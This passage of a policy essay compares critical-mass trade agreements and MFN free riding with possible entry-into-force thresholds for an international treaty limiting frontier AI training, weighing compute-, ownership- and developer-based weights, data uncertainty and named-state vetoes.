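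That is a good answer for a country that exports the products on the list, but it does little for one whose exports the large economies left out. It also does not fully answer the objection to new rules, as opposed to tariff cuts. Once the main markets have adopted common rules on electronic commerce, a country that joins later will find it hard to change them.

Low proposed safeguards against this problem. Any member could take part in the discussions and join later without having to give anything in return for entry. Members would not allow an agreement that helped one group while harming another and produced no overall gain. If there was an overall gain but some countries were left worse off, the winners should compensate them, perhaps through concessions on another subject.

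Low would also have required consensus of the whole WTO to adopt the result, which would restore the veto that critical mass was meant to avoid. He expected members to find it difficult to block the launch of such talks without a sound reason if the proposal was serious and widely supported. India's lone opposition to the investment agreement in 2026 suggests that this was too optimistic, although India would say its reasons were sound.

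Critics also object that critical-mass agreements remove easy sectors from wider bargains. In a broad round, a country that exports beef can refuse a deal on computers until computer exporters open their farm markets. If those exporters can get free trade in computers through a separate agreement, the beef exporter loses that leverage. On this view, the ITA made a later deal on agriculture a little less likely.

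The main reply is that linking all sectors has not worked well either. The Doha Round kept agriculture, industrial goods and services in one package and failed to deliver it. The Uruguay Round succeeded, but Ludema and Mayda found that bargaining had lowered tariffs least in agriculture, prepared food, textiles and footwear, even though the negotiations covered all of these. The critics could answer that tariff cuts in those sectors would have been even smaller without the link. Neither side can settle the point from the record, because it doesn't show what would have happened in the 1990s without the ITA.

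The same finding complicates Gallagher and Stoler's proposal. Ludema and Mayda attribute the small cuts in agriculture partly to the large number of modest exporters, each with little reason to make concessions for an agreement that would benefit all of them. A critical mass in agriculture would therefore need many more countries than it did for computers. Gallagher and Stoler's proposal may still be an improvement, since consensus among all members is even harder to reach, but the ITA is not good evidence that it would work for farm goods.

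In *The WTO and the rise of plurilateralism*, Basedow (2018) warns that plurilateral agreements could split the trading system and leave some countries without a say, but argues that smaller groups are often better suited to the work as negotiations move from cutting tariffs to aligning regulations. Basedow draws on the EU, where some member states integrate further than others, and concludes that such groups need transparency, trust and close ties to the shared institutions.

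The Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank that favours free trade, wants plurilaterals to stay open to all members and eventually include everyone. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Membership of the first ITA grew from 29 governments to 82, but only 50 of them joined the expansion, and the large emerging economies have stayed out of the medicines agreement for three decades.

### If participants could withhold the benefits

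The United States has recently gone further than critics of individual agreements by attacking the MFN rule that creates the free-rider problem. John Jay made the same complaint in 1787, when he reported to Congress that if France gave up a great deal for a privilege from the United States, the Dutch could not claim the same privilege for nothing. The United States did not fully accept unconditional MFN in its trade treaties until 1923.

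Other governments accepted the rule earlier but tried to limit it. A German–Swiss treaty of 1904 lowered tariffs only on certain mountain cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for a month each year above 800 metres. Ludema and Mayda note that shared customs codes now leave less room for such narrow definitions.

If members could limit tariff cuts to the countries that joined, an exporting country that stayed out would not benefit from them, and the case for a threshold of 80 or 90 per cent would be much weaker. CPTPP members, for example, could keep their tariff cuts from outsiders and were content to start with any six ratifications. Limiting the cuts to members would also make staying out more expensive, so an agreement that began with half the market might attract the rest later.

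Ludema and Mayda's results give the American position some support, since they suggest that free riding under MFN kept American tariffs well above what full participation would have produced. But their papers do not compare MFN with a world without it, and they leave out its benefits, such as making it harder for a government to negotiate a concession with one country and then undercut it by offering another country a better deal.

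Wong compares regional agreements with and without MFN. Without MFN, countries lose more by being outside agreements. Larger countries therefore have more reason to stay in them, and fewer agreements leave the small countries out. But when the same agreements would form either way, total welfare is higher with MFN. It is lower only when dropping the rule brings in a small country that would otherwise have been left out.

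Limiting a tariff cut to participants also has practical drawbacks. Customs officers have to establish where each product was made, which is difficult for a computer with parts from six countries. Participants' own factories would also still pay tariffs on components from outside the group. Cheap components were much of the ITA's attraction, so a closed agreement might have been worth less to its members than an open one with some free riders.

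Some agreements need high thresholds for reasons other than MFN. The TPP's members could already withhold their tariff cuts from outsiders, and Amount A has nothing to do with MFN. In both, the threshold keeps governments from being bound unless the country whose concessions they wanted also joins. Excluding that country would not give them those concessions.

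## Thresholds weighted by compute or by share of AI developers

Governments have no agreement that limits or supervises the training of the most advanced AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one, with fifteen articles, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The draft calls for a review conference three years after the agreement takes effect, but no article sets the conditions for it to take effect.

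### What the drafts provide

The thresholds in the MIRI draft limit what a developer may train. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². The proposal *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) likewise has a "Moratorium Threshold" for the computing power used in development. None of these thresholds measures how many countries, or which ones, have joined.

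An earlier version of the MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave governments 120 days from entry into force to move their AI chips into declared facilities, again apparently without specifying when the treaty would enter into force. Under the default rule in the law of treaties, every negotiating state would first have to consent. That would work for two countries, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the agreement as bilateral, with others joining later. If fifty governments negotiated the text, any one of them could prevent it from entering into force.

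*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union as the closest precedent. A treaty between two countries needs no coverage threshold because neither is bound until both ratify. Even so, START took three years to enter into force.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, sets its threshold for entry into force by number of states. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three from Council members. The convention exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in general use, as *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* explains, so it would not restrict the training runs that worry MIRI.

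Neither the MIRI drafts nor the Council of Europe convention weights entry into force by compute or by companies, so the thresholds below are illustrations.

### Four possible weights

The most obvious measure is the compute located in each country. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. These estimates, published in October 2026, come mainly from customs records and include the chips China makes itself.

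Negotiators could instead assign compute to the home country of its owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. Some of the remaining compute also belonged to American owners, so the total American share was higher than that of the five companies.

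A third measure would count leading developers by the home country of their parent company, as Annex I of the Amount A convention does for large multinationals. The five developers with the most compute are probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, all American, so a list limited to them would give the United States all the weight.

The compute and developer measures cover quite different things. According to the medians in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five developers used the computing power of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) in December 2025. The world total was around 20 million, so roughly two thirds of the compute was used for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements or serving cloud customers.

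The fourth candidate is chip production. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Counting factories would therefore give Taiwan nearly all the weight, while counting chip designers would give most of it to the United States. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of world compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder.

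### The blocking test

A party can block an agreement alone if it holds more than 40 per cent of the weight when the threshold is 60 per cent, more than 25 per cent when it is 75 per cent, or more than 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

| Measure | US share (%) | China's share (%) | Threshold 60% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location | 72 | About 10 | US can meet it alone | US blocks | US blocks; China is on the line |
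| Compute by owner's home country | At least 71 | Just over 5 | US can meet it alone | US can probably meet it alone | US blocks |
| Five developers with most compute | 100 | 0 | US can meet it alone | US can meet it alone | US can meet it alone |
| Those five and six Chinese developers | 45 | 55 | Both block | Both block | Both block |
| Fabrication of leading chips | Small | Small | Taiwan can meet it alone | Taiwan can meet it alone | Taiwan can probably meet it alone |

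The United States can also block entry into force wherever the table shows that it can meet the threshold alone. With a threshold of 60 per cent of compute, the agreement could enter into force with the United States as its only party, and would then bind American developers but not their Chinese competitors. Adding a minimum number of ratifications, like the thirty in the Amount A convention, would bring in more countries but not necessarily China.

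With a threshold of 75 per cent of AI compute by location, the United States would need another three percentage points, which could come from a few allies. China's position becomes important only at 90 per cent. The United States and China together have 82 per cent, so they would need eight points from others. Without China, every other country with AI compute would have to join, and the total would be almost exactly 90 per cent, so China would gain a formal veto if its share were 10.1 per cent instead of 10.

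The five large American companies owned 71 per cent of compute in late 2025, so reaching a 75 per cent threshold based on ownership would depend on smaller owners. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, owned most of the compute it used, which would add about three points. CoreWeave, an American company that rents compute to OpenAI, would probably add the last point. China could not block an agreement by this measure unless the threshold were at least about 95 per cent.

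The developer measure changes most with which companies are listed. Adding one Chinese company to the five American ones gives China a 17 per cent share, enough to block an agreement with a 90 per cent threshold. Adding two gives it 29 per cent, enough to block at 75 per cent, and adding four gives it 44 per cent, enough to block at 60 per cent. Epoch AI's study of Chinese AI companies' revenue covers six leading firms, and if all six were listed, China would have a larger share than the United States.

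Weighting the companies by revenue would reverse this. Epoch AI estimates that the six Chinese firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Counting only these eight companies, China would have about 9 per cent of the weight and the United States about 91, so the United States could meet a 90 per cent threshold alone. The tax negotiators could identify large multinationals from published revenue and profit, but AI negotiators would have to agree on what makes a developer "leading", and each government would know how a proposed definition affected its own weight.

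Taiwan presents a different problem because China claims it and it is not a party to most treaties. It could join the Information Technology Agreement years before it entered the WTO because that agreement was open to separate customs territories as well as states. A security treaty would probably be open only to states. If the entry clause counted Taiwan's chip production but Taiwan could not ratify, the other countries could never reach the threshold. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Taiwan is outside that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and accepts inspections under a separate arrangement. The clause could leave Taiwan's production out of the total, but the threshold would then no longer cover most of the world's chip production.

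### Figures too uncertain for a treaty

Whether China could block an agreement with a 90 per cent threshold depends on which dataset the negotiators use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China at 15 per cent, which would let China block comfortably. The bank MUFG still used these shares in its chart *Relative AI Computational Power* in February 2026. The newer dataset's figure of 10 per cent does not necessarily mean that China's share has fallen, because the older dataset covered large supercomputers, while the newer one estimates where chips of all kinds have gone.

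The unit used to measure compute also affects who can block an agreement. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, China's share of the compute in Epoch AI's ownership data is about 5 per cent when measured in arithmetic operations but about 11 per cent when measured in electrical power, presumably because its chips do less work per watt. Owners in China could therefore together block an agreement with a 90 per cent threshold if the unit were power, but not if it were operations.

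Smuggling could have the same effect. The ownership figures exclude chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the world total already includes these chips under other owners, counting them as Chinese would raise China's share to about 9 per cent at the median and 13 per cent at the top of the range. Nobody could tell from public information whether China's share was above or below 10 per cent.

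The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its charts as lower bounds because so little is known about the country's computing infrastructure. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, suggests that the best one can hope for is that the American government secretly has a credible estimate. A secret estimate would be of little use to a depositary who had to announce publicly that the threshold had been met.

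The data on companies have gaps as well. Epoch AI (2026) has so far estimated compute use only for the largest American developers, partly because its researchers know that industry better. Even these estimates have wide ranges, and Google DeepMind, for instance, may have used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that some data centres have several owners and that a significant minority of compute falls into an "Other" category.

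The ITA participants relied on the WTO Secretariat for the 92.5 per cent figure. The MIRI draft would create a technical body to track chips, but that body would exist only once the agreement was in force, so it could not certify that the condition for entry into force had been met. Governments would have to appoint someone else to count the chips beforehand.

A 2025 American export rule, since rescinded, shows that compute shares can be written into law. It required approved cloud companies to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced compute in a first tier of countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single second-tier country, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The rule was much easier to apply than a treaty threshold would be, because each company only had to count its own chips.

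### Shares that move while governments ratify

A table of compute shares might become useless within a year or two, whereas the GATT's table of trade shares took decades. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would grow almost eighteenfold in the three years START took to enter into force, and the chips that existed at signature would make up less than 6 per cent of the total. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

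Countries have not grown at the same pace, so their shares have changed. Epoch AI found that the five large American companies raised their combined share from 63 to 71 per cent in less than two years. By 2031 the Gulf states and India may have data centres large enough to give them a noticeable weight.

Governments could also change their weight on purpose. A government that expected a compute threshold would have a reason to build data centres before the count, whereas nobody builds an export industry to gain votes in a tariff agreement. This incentive would work against an agreement meant to slow the growth of AI. If no other country added compute, the United States could pass a 75 per cent threshold alone by adding a sixth to the compute on its territory, and China could gain a veto by slightly more than tripling its own.

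The TPP's negotiators avoided a similar problem by naming 2013 as the reference year for GDP. AI negotiators could choose a date before the talks began, so that later construction would not count. Nobody could then manipulate the weights, but they would be out of date by the time the agreement entered into force. A count taken close to entry into force would be more current but open to manipulation.

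Concealment distorts the result in the other direction. Suppose participants have 95 units of compute and an outsider declares 5 but hides another 5. Official coverage is 95 per cent, but true coverage is about 90 per cent. Hiding chips reduces the outsider's weight and may lose it a veto, but if it wants to keep training, it has no use for a veto over an agreement it does not intend to join.

Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can be found, because they have a large footprint, give off a lot of heat, and have transmission lines visible from space. They would send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that none had been converted into a data centre. Smaller clusters are harder to find. Tax negotiators had a much easier job identifying companies, because a multinational with 20 billion euros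 of revenue cannot hide its headquarters.

Even a declared data centre may be hard to assign to a country. As the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, people can use AI chips remotely from anywhere. If a Chinese developer rents servers in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips count for Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership and China by developer. If the purpose is to control who trains what, the count by developer is the relevant one, but it is also the hardest to obtain.

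### When one outsider is enough

In a tariff agreement, the cost of free riding grows with the outsiders' share of the market, so 95 per cent coverage is nearly as good as 100. A ban on superintelligence, however, would fail if a single outsider built it.

Based on figures for the end of 2025, the 5 per cent of compute left outside would be about 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with that much could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Raising the threshold to 99.99 per cent would barely help, because the outsiders would still have about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half their rated speed, these would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in twelve days.

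That limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations, so an outsider that exceeded the limit would not necessarily have built anything dangerous. But the calculation shows why no percentage of world compute could guarantee that a ban works.

Compute shares also understate how much China matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Adding China, which has 10 per cent of compute, would therefore make the delay about four times as long, because the delay depends on how close the remaining developers are to the frontier. These are rough guesses, and the second is especially uncertain because it depends on which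 countries could still buy chips.

The MIRI draft relies more on enforcement against outsiders than on coverage. Participants would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, could impose sanctions, and as a last resort could sabotage or bomb a facility. The strength of these measures depends on who controls the supply chain. The Netherlands has little AI compute, but its company ASML is the only maker of the machines that TSMC uses to produce advanced chips. Dutch participation might therefore restrain an outsider more than that of a country with ten times as many data centres.

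An agreement that merely supervised AI development would be closer to the trade cases. If it required developers to test new models for several months before release, developers outside it could win customers during those months, but only as many as their computing capacity let them serve. Participants with 90 per cent of total capacity might tolerate that loss, as the ITA's participants tolerated theirs. A coverage threshold could therefore work reasonably well, although the United States could still prevent it from being met by staying out.

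### The veto, and naming states outright

Weighting by compute lets the countries most advanced in AI decide whether rules for AI take effect. Most of the world would have almost no weight, although MIRI argues for a ban on the grounds that superintelligence would endanger everyone. The two versions of MIRI's draft handle this problem differently. In the earlier version, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries sat on a council that took most decisions by majority. In the November 2025 version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each can veto its decisions.

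One objection is that an agreement without the leading powers would achieve little. Scher and colleagues write that "the viability of any agreement" would require both leading powers to take part. This is hard to dispute for a ban but less clear for supervision, because governments could still set conditions for AI systems sold in their own markets, much as they apply the minimum tax to foreign multinationals through national law. The American exemption from parts of that tax suggests that strong objections from Washington would limit what such a group could do.

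But the reply supports only a rule that requires both countries, and most of the compute thresholds in the table give the United States a veto but can be met without China. Negotiators could fix this by requiring a share of the compute outside the largest country. When compute is counted by location, China has 10 of the 28 percentage points outside the United States, so a threshold of 65 per cent of that remainder could not be met without China. A second condition would have to require the largest country itself, and it would be simpler for the agreement to name the United States and China.

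Naming the required states is simpler than weighting them because it needs no data, and no government can change the result by building or hiding a data centre. The eight governments that started the GATT provisionally in 1948 used this method, as did the negotiators of the NPT. Article IX of the NPT required ratification by the United Kingdom, the United States, the Soviet Union and forty other states. The treaty entered into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature.

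Requiring ratification by a long list of states can delay a treaty as much as a high threshold can. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. The negotiators chose these states because they had nuclear reactors. The treaty was still not in force in 2025, partly because the United States and China had signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed.

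An AI clause modeled on the NPT's might name the United States and China and require ten or twenty other ratifications. Compute data could still help negotiators decide which other states to name, since a rough estimate would be enough. The list would become outdated if another country reached the frontier before the treaty took effect. A fallback clause that let the rest proceed without a named state would remove the protection the list was meant to give. Naming a state also would not keep it in the agreement once the treaty was in force. In the MIRI draft, a party can leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large chip clusters, and the other parties remain bound.
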